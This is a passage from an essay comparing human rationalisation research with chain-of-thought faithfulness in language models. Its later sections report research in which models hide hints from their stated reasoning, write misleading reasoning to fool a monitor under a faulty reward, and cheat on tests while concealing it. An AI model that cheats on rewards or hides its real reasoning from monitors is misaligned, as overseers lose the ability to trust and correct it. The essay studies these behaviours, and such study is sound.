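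Evans and colleagues concluded that the records were partly a guide to people's reasoning and partly rationalisation. But the researchers could only compare what people said with the answers they gave. Researchers can't run a truncation test on people, because they can't delete a person's premises halfway through a thought.

### How dual-process theory began

Rationalisation was central to dual-process theory from the start. The theory grew out of research on Peter Wason's selection task, in which a person sees four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

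The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 2 could break it, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. In results Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, only 4% of people chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose just the A.

One explanation is *matching bias*, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Adding the word "not" helps separate matching from logic. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side does *not* have an even number on the other. The right cards are then A and 2, since a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Someone who just picks the cards mentioned will get this version right and the original wrong, without reasoning any better.

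Wason and Jonathan Evans asked people to explain their choices in 1975. Evans and colleagues later wrote that people showed no insight into the bias that had apparently produced their choices, and gave logical-sounding reasons for them after the fact. Wason and Evans proposed that one type of thought determined the choice and another produced the explanation. Evans and Stanovich (2013) count the 1975 paper among the origins of modern dual-process theories of reasoning.

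Evans and Wason (1976) then tested a prediction of the theory by giving separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, telling each group that its solution was correct, and asking for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had been given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. So neither fluency nor confidence is good evidence that an explanation describes how someone reached an answer.

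Participants in this experiment had to defend a solution that someone else had chosen, so their reasons could not have produced it. This doesn't show that people's reasons play no part in producing their own answers. Even in the 1975 study, people may have rationalised because the experimenters asked them to justify their answers. Ericsson and Simon had similarly criticised questions that lead people to infer motives they can't remember.

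Eye-tracking let researchers study the task without asking people for their reasons. People mostly look at the cards they end up choosing, as one would expect if a card catches their attention and they then make a case for it. Ball, Lucas and Philips (2005), in *Eye-Movements and Reasoning*, reported eye-movement evidence of rationalisation on versions of the task about permissions and obligations. But Evans and Ball (2010), in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, reanalysed an earlier set of eye movements and found that logic also mattered. People looked at the cards favoured by matching bias for about equally long, but whether they selected a card depended strongly on its logical status. If reasoning had only defended choices already made, logic should not have mattered so much. Evans had helped to create the rationalisation theory, but he and Ball concluded that although people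 have to attend to a card before choosing it, reasoning also affects the choice.

### A default answer that deliberation may correct

Later versions of the theory gave deliberation more to do. Many people know the two types of thinking as System 1 and System 2, and *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* describes how models based on them spread through psychology, economics and philosophy. The most influential version is the *default-interventionist* model. On a problem where belief and logic conflict, it works like this:

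1. The problem quickly triggers an intuitive answer. For the argument about roses, this is "yes, roses are flowers".
2. The person either gives that answer or stops to deliberate, which takes working memory.
3. Someone who deliberates may find reasons to keep the intuitive answer, or may replace it, for instance by thinking of dogs and changing to "no".
4. If deliberation never starts or fails to find the error, the intuitive answer stands.

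The model allows that intuition can be right and deliberation can be wrong. A lucky guess is correct without any deliberation, and people sometimes go wrong because they think too much. The model also implies that the same paragraph of reasons can be produced in two ways. If someone changed their answer after thinking of a counterexample, the reasoning affected the answer. But the reasoning may have had no effect if they kept their first answer and then explained it.

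If correct answers to conflict problems require deliberation, hindering deliberation should produce more belief-based errors. Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested this in 2005 by giving some people only ten seconds to judge each argument. These people showed more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions than people with no time limit.

In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys occupied people's working memory while they reasoned. He gave 308 psychology students eight logic problems. Half were conflict problems, such as "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk", which is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. Before each problem, some students saw a pattern of dots on a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds and had to reproduce it after answering. The pattern was an easy row of three dots for some of these students and a harder arrangement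 of four for others.

The dots had no effect on no-conflict problems, so they were not simply making the problems harder to read. On conflict problems, accuracy fell as the memory task got harder. Students in the top third for working memory did 13% worse with the hard pattern than with none, those in the middle third did 16% worse, and those in the bottom third did 22% worse. The drop in the bottom third suggests that even students with less working memory deliberated at least sometimes, because the dots would have had no deliberation to disrupt if these students had always just gone with their beliefs.

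Deliberation does produce some correct answers, so reasoning can't only ever defend intuition. Evans (2019) accepts this in *Reflections on reflection*. He points out that in the original theory deliberation rationalised intuitive choices, whereas most later versions emphasised its role in reaching conclusions. In his own model, deliberation sometimes overturns the first answer but normally produces reasons to support it. This is the most defensible form of the intuition account because it explains the effects of time pressure and memory load while keeping the claim that most stated reasons are defences.

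### Correct answers that come at once

The default-interventionist model also claims that on conflict problems people usually think of the wrong answer before the right one. Experiments that use time pressure or memory load don't test this directly because, as Bago and De Neys point out, people who need time to find the right answer might start deliberating straight away, without ever considering the wrong one.

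A more direct test is the *two-response* experiment, in which people are asked to give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. When Valerie Thompson and colleagues did this, people spent little time rethinking and hardly ever changed their answer. If their final answer was correct, their first one usually had been too. But the people who were right at first might have ignored the instruction and deliberated before giving their first answer.

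Bago and De Neys tried to make that impossible. Their first experiment used only instructions, the second a strict deadline, the third a memory task, and the fourth both the deadline and the memory task. To set the deadline, they measured how long a separate group took to read the problems and click on an answer at random, which was 2.92 seconds for one kind of problem and 2.62 for the other. They gave people three seconds for the first answer, which left almost no time beyond reading and clicking.

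They used logic problems like the one about roses, and probability problems. In one kind of probability problem, a group contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and a person picked at random is funny. Many people's intuition is that this person is a clown. But accountants outnumber clowns by 199 to 1, so "accountant" is the better answer unless being funny is at least 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants.

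The default-interventionist model predicts that people start with the wrong answer and then either keep it or correct it. But Bago and De Neys found that people often gave the correct answer first, and the results hardly varied between the four experiments. People gave these answers quickly and with high confidence, which is not how people usually guess, although some must have been lucky guesses because each problem had only two options. Later two-response experiments had the same result. Most people get conflict problems wrong, but many of those who end up with the right answer had it from the start.

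People also seem to register the logic of a problem when they aren't trying to. Simon Handley and colleagues (2011), whose experiment Bago and De Neys describe, asked people to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable. A conclusion such as "Roses are flowers" should then be equally easy to judge whatever premises come before it. But people were slower and made more mistakes when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity. In other experiments, people who gave the biased answer to a conflict problem took longer and felt less confident than they did on a no-conflict problem, as if they had half noticed that something was wrong. Some psychologists dispute how to interpret this indirect evidence.

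Bago and De Neys suggest that a problem can trigger both a belief-based intuition and a logical one, and that the answer depends on which is stronger. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* presents a related model, based on how long people inspect each part of an argument, in which belief and logic operate in parallel and conflicts between them take time to resolve. Logical intuitions probably come from practice. Someone who has seen many arguments like the one about roses may recognise the fallacy much as a fluent reader recognises a word.

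These findings are a problem for the default-interventionist model, but they make rationalisation look more common. Under that model, a correct answer to a conflict problem was fairly good evidence that someone had deliberated, and therefore that their reasons had helped produce the answer. It is weaker evidence if people can also find the correct answer by intuition. Suppose a logic teacher sees at once that the argument about roses fails and, when a student asks why, says that dogs need water too. This is a good justification, but she may have thought of the dogs only after the student asked. Ericsson and Simon's point about practice suggests that she may have had no intermediate steps to report.

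However, two-response experiments can't show whether people's explanations are accurate, because they mostly record answers and confidence, not reasons. The first answer resembles the one a model gives when it has to answer without a chain of thought. When the first answer matches the final one, the person may not have needed the reasoning in between. Even then, the teacher might accurately describe what she recognised.

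### Prior answers and faithfulness

The intuition account predicts that reasons will be least faithful when the person already has a strong answer, whether or not the task is formal. The argument about roses can be rewritten in invented words: all blickets need water, daxes need water, so daxes are blickets. Both versions are formal and take the same number of steps to check, so the necessity account gives no reason to expect more faithful reasoning about one than the other. The intuition account predicts that people will be more likely to rationalise about the roses, because they already believe that roses are flowers and have no opinion about daxes.

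Everyday judgements should vary in the same way. Someone who has long suspected that a friend is angry with them will probably take a week's silence as a sign of that anger and give reasons that mostly support the suspicion. If the silence comes from a new colleague, they have no suspicion to defend and may weigh the possible explanations.

On a long task, the necessity and intuition accounts can both be right. A couple who love a house may need to write out the sums to see whether they can afford it, and still keep lowering their estimate for repairs until the total fits their budget. As with the company valuation, a strong prior answer may then reduce disclosure more than dependence.

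To test this view, researchers have to measure how strong the first answer is, since they can't tell from the subject matter. A trained logician may have an instant answer even to a question about made-up things like blickets and daxes, while someone who knows nothing about plants may have no view on whether roses are flowers. For people, researchers could record the first answer in a two-response experiment and the person's confidence in it.

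A model's closest equivalent to an intuition is the probability it gives each answer before it writes anything. This differs from unaided ability, because a model can strongly favour a wrong answer. If its chain of thought ends in that same wrong answer, the necessity score can't show whether the reasoning had any chance of changing it.

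## The view that stated reasoning is shaped by its audience and by training

On the audience account, stated reasoning depends on who will read, judge or reward it. For people, this is whoever they want to convince, while for models the influence comes mainly from training, in which developers reward some texts over others. The account could explain why someone picks particular reasons, whereas a strong prior answer can explain only why they defend the conclusion. For example, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance might describe its borders to a colleague but tell the patient that she has seen it a thousand times. Her explanation changes with her listener, even though the way she reached the diagnosis does not.

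### Reasoning as argument

The best-known version of this view for human reasoning is the *argumentative theory*. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and evaluate other people's arguments. Listeners gain from what others tell them, but speakers may lie or be wrong, so listeners check whether they trust the speaker and whether the claim fits what they already believe. If a listener won't take the speaker's word for a claim, the speaker can show that it follows from premises the listener accepts.

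The theory separates inference from argument. An inference is a mental process that produces a new belief, and Mercier and Sperber claim that people are only ever aware of its result. An argument is a set of premises and a conclusion that someone can consider or say aloud, and its steps need not match those of any inference. They give the example of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people believe that they exist without looking for a reason, so the argument can convince them without describing how they came to believe it. (Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour by what seems plausible.)

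Mercier and Sperber accept that people sometimes reach a belief by reflecting on reasons, but they argue that reasoning is better adapted to persuading others, just as human feet can be used for running but are better adapted to walking. Their main evidence is that people mostly look for arguments on their own side, even when they are thinking alone. This habit helps people persuade others but makes it harder to find the truth.

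### People who rejected their own arguments

If people reason in order to persuade, they should be easily satisfied with their own arguments and harder to satisfy with other people's. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 237 people, who answered five logic problems with five possible answers each and explained their choices. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

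When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the 108 analysed participants who hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones, so they were partly responding to the logic. In a second experiment, which first asked for a quick intuitive answer, 58% rejected their own argument.

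The trick misled participants about both who had written the argument and which answer they had given. Someone who simply stuck with the answer the experimenters attributed to them would therefore count as rejecting their own argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect how they judged them. People may therefore look harder at an argument because they disagree with its conclusion, regardless of who wrote it.

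Trouche and colleagues showed that people will write down reasons that wouldn't convince them if they disagreed with the conclusion. The experiment also can't show that people's explanations were unfaithful. Someone who chose an answer because of a bad argument and wrote that argument down reported their reasoning accurately, even if they later rejected the argument.

### Replies to the argumentative theory

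One reply is that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people may since have adapted it to reflecting and making important decisions. De Neys's memory experiment gives this some support, since his students had nobody to persuade and still solved more conflict problems when they were free to deliberate. Mercier and Sperber can accept that reasoning sometimes corrects a mistake, so the disagreement is about how often it does.

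Critics also object that the theory treats skill at arguing as a single ability. Judging whether a premise is true or relevant is different from judging whether a conclusion follows from it, and researchers may learn little about one ability from an experiment on the other. This matters when comparing tasks, because logic problems mostly test the second ability, while everyday disagreements are often about the premises.

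The 1983 belief-bias experiments raise a further difficulty for the theory, because asking students for reasons didn't change which arguments they accepted. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people who expect to defend their opinions prepare to do so even in private. But that reply would make the theory hard to test, because it could then explain both the presence and the absence of an audience effect.

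The theory doesn't clearly predict more faithful reasoning on formal tasks. These tasks should push people towards better arguments, because a competent reader can check a proof whatever they think of its author. But a better argument isn't necessarily a more accurate report of how the author reached the conclusion. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the guesses and dead ends that led to it.

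### What training rewards

The argument for language models is based on how developers train them. Models first learn to predict text that people have written, including textbook solutions, essays and legal opinions. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people wrote much of this text to convince readers, and a model that imitates it well will write justifications too.

Developers often use preference training, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters can't see how the model reached its answer, so they can only judge the text. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, warn that this may favour explanations that sound plausible over faithful ones.

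Reasoning models also get a lot of training on tasks with checkable answers, where only the final answer earns a reward. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from OpenAI, describes this training as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. Such training encourages the model to depend on its written reasoning, but it does not directly reward disclosing a hint.

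Developers can more easily train models this way on formal tasks. They can check the answer to a long algebra problem against an answer key, but they have no key for whether a silent friend is annoyed, so they may have to ask people or another model which response is better. A model could then learn to write reasoning that leads to correct answers in algebra, but reasoning that sounds sensible when the question is about a friend. If its answers depended more on its reasoning in algebra than in questions about friends, the training could be the cause, even if both tasks were equally hard for the model.

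*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe, even if the developer never scores the reasoning.

### Differences between models

If training matters, models that find the same questions equally hard should still differ in how much they disclose. *Lie to Me* compared 12 open-weight reasoning models across 41,832 runs. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the prompts contained six kinds of hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

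Four of the models had almost the same accuracy without hints but very different disclosure rates:

| Model | Accuracy without hints | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3% | 81.0% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 72.4% | 60.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 39.7% |

These models all saw the same hints, so the differences are hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions or the computation needed to use a hint. The match isn't perfect, because the accuracies come from models that wrote out their reasoning, and some models may have needed to do so more than others.

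The paper concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. Its evidence that size is a poor predictor is fairly strong. The number of parameters active for each token explained only about 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, differed by 24.7 percentage points in disclosure rate. The evidence for training method is weaker, since six models listed simply as trained with reinforcement learning include both the highest and the lowest rates. The smaller OLMo model, from the same developer as the larger one, disclosed hints only 56.9% of the time. The models also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the large differences between them.

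Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed the hint 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, 77.7% when it was a leaked grading key, and 79.4% when it was an answer from unauthorised access. The paper suggests this may be because developers trained models to point out wrongdoing. Older results don't consistently fit this explanation. Anthropic found that with similar hints about unauthorised access, DeepSeek-R1 was faithful 19% of the time, below its average of 39%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above its average.

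Figures from different experiments are hard to compare. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, between the overall rates that Anthropic and *Lie to Me* reported for it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), a Redwood Research project covering thirty models, couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1 and found that the rate depended heavily on which model judged the reasoning. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed the influence of hints fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. But OpenAI shows only summaries of these models' reasoning, which could explain part of the drop.

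A comparison within each model avoids some of these problems. By the same keyword count, all 12 models in *Lie to Me*, including GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned hints more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers, with averages of about 87.5% and 28.6%. The question and the hint were the same for both texts, but the final answer is the part written for the user. This fits the audience account, though a final answer may also leave out a hint because the answer is short.

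### Hints that agree with the answer

Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. In one condition, the prompt ended with a developer's note saying that the correct answer was (A). R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 puzzles where (A) was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where (A) was right (1.4%). With a weaker hint, which said that the user thought the answer was (A), the figures were 29.8% and 4%.

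The puzzles were equally easy in both cases, and R1 solved all but one without a hint. One explanation, in line with the audience account, is that a note needs a comment only when it contradicts the reasoning. But a contradictory note also gave R1 more to work out. R1 often solved the puzzle correctly and then looked for a reading of the question that would make (A) right, so it may have mentioned the note because the note had become part of the problem.

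Failing to mention a helpful note isn't necessarily unfaithful either, since R1 could reach the right answer without it. A change in how often R1 rechecked its work is better evidence of an undisclosed influence. Its chains of thought showed signs of rechecking on about 62% of puzzles without a hint, 45.2% with a helpful note and 99.7% with a harmful one. R1 seems to have checked less because of the helpful note, without mentioning the note in its reasoning. When a harmful note changed the answer to (A), R1 disclosed it in 30 of 31 cases.

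The pattern resembles what Trouche and colleagues found in people, who examined an argument more closely when they disagreed with its conclusion. It also extends beyond R1. All thirty models in the Redwood project disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Some of the models might have found the correct answer on a second attempt without the hint. On questions that a model never got right without the hint, the median gap was smaller, at 19 points, but every model still showed one.

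### Training one model in different ways

Training different copies of one model better isolates the effect of training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) did this with two small models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code, science or instruction following, where a program can check whether a response meets stated requirements. They then ran cue tests in which a second model judged from the chain of thought whether the cue had affected the answer.

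The score multiplies the share of affected cases that the monitor catches by the share of unaffected cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The table shows the average gains on science, code and general questions up to the best point in the first 300 training steps, and after that point.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
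|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

So the choice of training data affected monitorability, and monitorability didn't simply rise with ability. The smaller model became much worse at its tasks after training on instruction following alone, even though its reasoning became easier to monitor. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that training on outcomes increased faithfulness only slightly in Anthropic's experiments.

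These results don't fit the simplest version of the argument about formal tasks. All four kinds of training had checkable answers, but science training helped least, and it slightly lowered one model's score on science questions. Scores on science, code and general questions also tended to rise and fall together. If training in one domain changes reasoning in others, there is less reason to expect large differences between tasks within a single model.

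The gains may also have come more from disclosure than from dependence. As monitorability rose, the models' answers and reasoning tended to draw more on the prompt, and the answers less on the reasoning. However, Xiong and colleagues tested dependence more directly by changing the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought. For the larger model, versions that scored well on monitorability usually followed the changed conclusion. The link was less consistent for the smaller model.

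### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Developers could also reward informative reasoning directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), start from *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property a monitor wants to detect in the output, then:

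I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is all the information the reasoning gives about the output. The first term on the right is the part about the property, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the second is the part about everything else, such as the program's layout. If a model needs its reasoning to do a task, the left side must be above zero, but all of that information could be in the second term. A necessary chain of thought can therefore be useless to a monitor that checks for the property. How useful it is depends on the trained model as well as the task.

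They demonstrated this on difficult mathematics problems, training a model with 7 billion parameters under a faulty rule that rewarded any negative number as much as the right answer. The model also earned a reward when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. On a problem about melting snowballs, the model wrote ordinary-looking reasoning that ended with "1/2" and then answered −50. The task was formal and hard, but the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. A defender of the necessity account could reply that only an honest answer needed the calculation, because anyone can write a negative number without calculating.

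Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a separate stage of training based on the measure. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and outputs. The reward compares an output's probability after its own chain with its average probability across all the chains. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 0.98, before an adjustment for the output's length. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given text, since it could otherwise raise its reward by inventing a private code.

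In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its score for complete and readable reasoning on graduate-level science questions from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The new training then recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42.4% of the loss on harder exam questions and 23.6% on competition mathematics.

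In another experiment, they started with a programming model they had trained to cheat on tests and hide it from a monitor. It cheated 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated 26.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. Much of the improvement came from the model writing honest reasoning that led to correct programs, so the training changed its behaviour as well as its openness.

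The evidence on dependence is weaker. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. On everyday ethical judgements, this share rose from 15% to 18% without a cue and from 24% to 32% with one. However, the margins of error overlapped, and the chains became about twice as long.

The reward also depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, which differs from how well it discloses the output's causes. The reasoning for the company valuation would score well if it stated every calculation, even if it never mentioned the client.

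### Equal difficulty and different training

Under the necessity account, two models that can't do a task without written reasoning must both depend on it, however their developers trained them. Under the audience account, training can still make models differ in faithfulness when a task is equally difficult for them. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same everyday judgements, one with an answer key based on majority opinion and the other with raters' preferences. If the copies then had the same necessity score but different results on the cue and inserted-error tests, difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

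Xiong et al. and Anwar et al. came close to this by comparing versions of the same model, but neither study held the necessity score fixed. Lewis-Lim et al. compared models trained on another model's reasoning with models trained in other ways, so the models they compared also differed in other respects.

The two accounts can both be right about tasks that are too long for a model to do without writing. Training can't remove a transformer's need to write down intermediate results for these tasks, but it can affect how readable those results are and whether the text mentions a hint. When a model can do a task without writing, as seems true of many commonsense tasks, its answer doesn't have to depend on the written reasoning at all, so training could matter more.

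## The view that the human and model patterns have no common cause

The necessity, intuition and audience accounts each offer one explanation for both people and language models. According to the separate-causes account, the human and model patterns are similar but have no common cause. A sceptic can support this view with criticisms that psychologists and AI researchers made separately. Some differences between tasks may come from the way researchers measured faithfulness. Where the differences are real, people and models may still produce them in different ways.

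### Belief bias as a readiness to say "valid"

In the 1983 belief-bias experiments, an argument's validity affected whether people accepted it mostly when the conclusion was unbelievable, so people seemed to reason better about conclusions they disbelieved. To measure how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, psychologists subtracted the share of invalid arguments people accepted from the share of valid ones they accepted. Most theories of belief bias tried to explain why believable conclusions made people worse at telling the two apart. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the difference between the shares doesn't measure this ability at all.

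They used signal detection theory, which psychologists also apply to perception and memory. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. Each argument seems more or less strong to a person, who says "valid" if the strength passes a threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid ones seem stronger than some valid ones. The distance between the average strengths of valid and invalid arguments measures how well the person can tell them apart, and the threshold measures how readily the person says "valid".

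Suppose strength averages 0 for invalid arguments and 1 for valid ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Belief doesn't affect strength, but people use a threshold of 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions and −0.5 for believable ones. The table compares this example with the results of one of Dube, Rotello and Heit's experiments, which Rotello and Heit (2014) report in *The neural correlates of belief bias*.

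| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| Example, believable | 93% | 69% | 24 |
| Experiment, unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| Experiment, believable | 86% | 61% | 25 |

In the example, people can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whatever the conclusion, but the difference between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments still falls from 38 points to 24. Most valid arguments had already passed the stricter threshold, so lowering it mainly leads people to accept more invalid ones.

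For the real data, the theory replaces the simple difference with

d′ = z(share of valid accepted) − z(share of invalid accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. This gives 1.08 − 0.28 = 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.47 − (−0.47) = 0.94 for unbelievable ones. The two values are fairly close, and Rotello and Heit report that believability didn't affect people's ability to tell the arguments apart in this experiment.

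If this is right, someone who accepts a believable conclusion may have assessed the premises in the usual way and may describe that assessment accurately, leaving out only that they would have held a conclusion they disbelieved to a stricter standard. Their stated reasons would not disclose this effect of belief, but their answer could still depend on those reasons. The selective-scrutiny explanation, which holds that people barely check the logic once they like the conclusion, would lose much of its support.

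### Whether belief also changes the reasoning

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that belief would produce the same data by making arguments seem stronger. In the example, keeping the threshold at 0.5 and raising both averages by 1 also makes people accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. The difference between the two explanations matters for faithfulness because, if belief changes how strong an argument seems, a person who says "the premises seemed to support it" is reporting a real impression without knowing its source.

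Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by showing 40 students only believable conclusions and another 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief strengthened every argument a group saw, the group would set a higher threshold, and the two groups would accept similar shares. But the first group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, and the second accepted 75% and 34%. Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief mostly changes the threshold. This assumes that people set their thresholds according to the arguments they see. If people instead used a fixed threshold, they would accept more arguments when belief made those arguments seem stronger, so Klauer and Kellen could still be right.

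Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 experiments in which 993 people rated their confidence in each judgement. People's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. But people may differ in ways the average doesn't show. Rotello and Heit report that an earlier paper by Trippas, Handley and Verde found an effect of belief on accuracy when people with higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex arguments. This makes some sense, because belief can interfere with reasoning only when people are reasoning about the argument.

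Another way to deal with the threshold is to show people two arguments and ask which is valid, so that a readiness to say "valid" doesn't help. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no belief bias when people saw both arguments together. When they could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. So belief can affect the quality of reasoning, but in this study the effect depended on how the arguments were displayed.

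The sceptic therefore has a good case against the claim that people generally reason worse about believable conclusions. But both sides agree that people accept believable conclusions more often, so this is not a case against belief bias itself.

### What the scores for models measure

A common way to score dependence is to count how often a model's answer changes when it answers without its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raised the concern that such scores partly track accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right without reasoning and 95% with it. It must give the same correct answer both times on at least 85% of the questions, so its dependence score can't exceed 15%. A model that gets 50% and 70% right could score anywhere from 20% to 80%. If a model is better at commonsense questions than at algebra, its commonsense reasoning will tend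 to look less important.

A defender of the necessity account would say this isn't an error, because a model that is right without its reasoning doesn't need it. That is a fair reply for easy questions, but it doesn't help with a weak model that picks (A) whenever it is stuck. On tasks far too hard for it, such a model would also give the same answer with and without reasoning, and so get a low dependence score.

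Disclosure rates have a different problem, which is that they depend on the judge. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer:

- 38 search patterns found disclosure in 74.4% of cases.
- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models judging whatever they missed, found it in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just a passing mention, found it in 69.7%.

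The gap between the panel's and Sonnet's figures was much larger for some hints than for others. When the hint was an opinion that the model might defer to, such as a professor's, the panel method found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. When it was a leaked grading key, the figures were 80.6% and 77.7%. The choice of judge therefore changes which hint models appear to disclose more often. *Lie to Me* used Sonnet's figures, which fitted the suggestion that developers had trained models to point out wrongdoing. The panel's figures don't fit it, because they show models disclosing an innocent opinion more often than a leaked key.

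A judge could create a difference between tasks in the same way. A model might mention a hint in passing when it writes about everyday matters but use it as a premise in a logic puzzle, and only a strict judge would treat the two differently. All three classifiers ranked Seed-1.6-Flash last of the 12 models and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in the top two, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from first under the panel method to seventh under Sonnet. A gap of ten or twenty points between tasks is therefore weak evidence of a real difference if it comes from papers that used different judges.

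### What a probe reads

When a probe decodes an answer early, it may be unclear what the probe has found. In the logic puzzles that Han and colleagues used, probes just before a wrong candidate's name mostly detected that name rather than the final answer. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the name to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

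In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues also copied the model's internal state from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. The model then wrote the first candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they did not intervene. The state just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write it, but the result still shows that researchers can change that name with little effect on the model's final answer.

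Their results on MMLU were the opposite. They trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict its final answer and the next option letter it would mention. At positions where the two differed, the probe for the final answer beat a simple guess by 63 points and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe beat the guess by 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself.

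The experiments on exam questions and logic puzzles differed in the model, the type of probe and the positions where the probes read, as well as in the task. Their opposite results therefore don't establish that models settle on an answer early for exam questions and late for logic puzzles, though Boppana and colleagues do suggest that models settle early on easy exam questions. Han and colleagues tried to run a matched comparison, but their probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the logic puzzles, so they couldn't identify what reversed the result.

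### Tests that go with particular tasks

Researchers also tend to use different tests for different tasks. They mostly run cue tests on multiple-choice knowledge questions. All 498 of Young's questions, for example, came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Truncation and inserted-error tests are more common in mathematics, where it is easy to find a step and change a number. On every task, models could both depend on their reasoning and hide what influenced their answers, but these tests would mostly show the dependence in mathematics and the hiding on knowledge questions.

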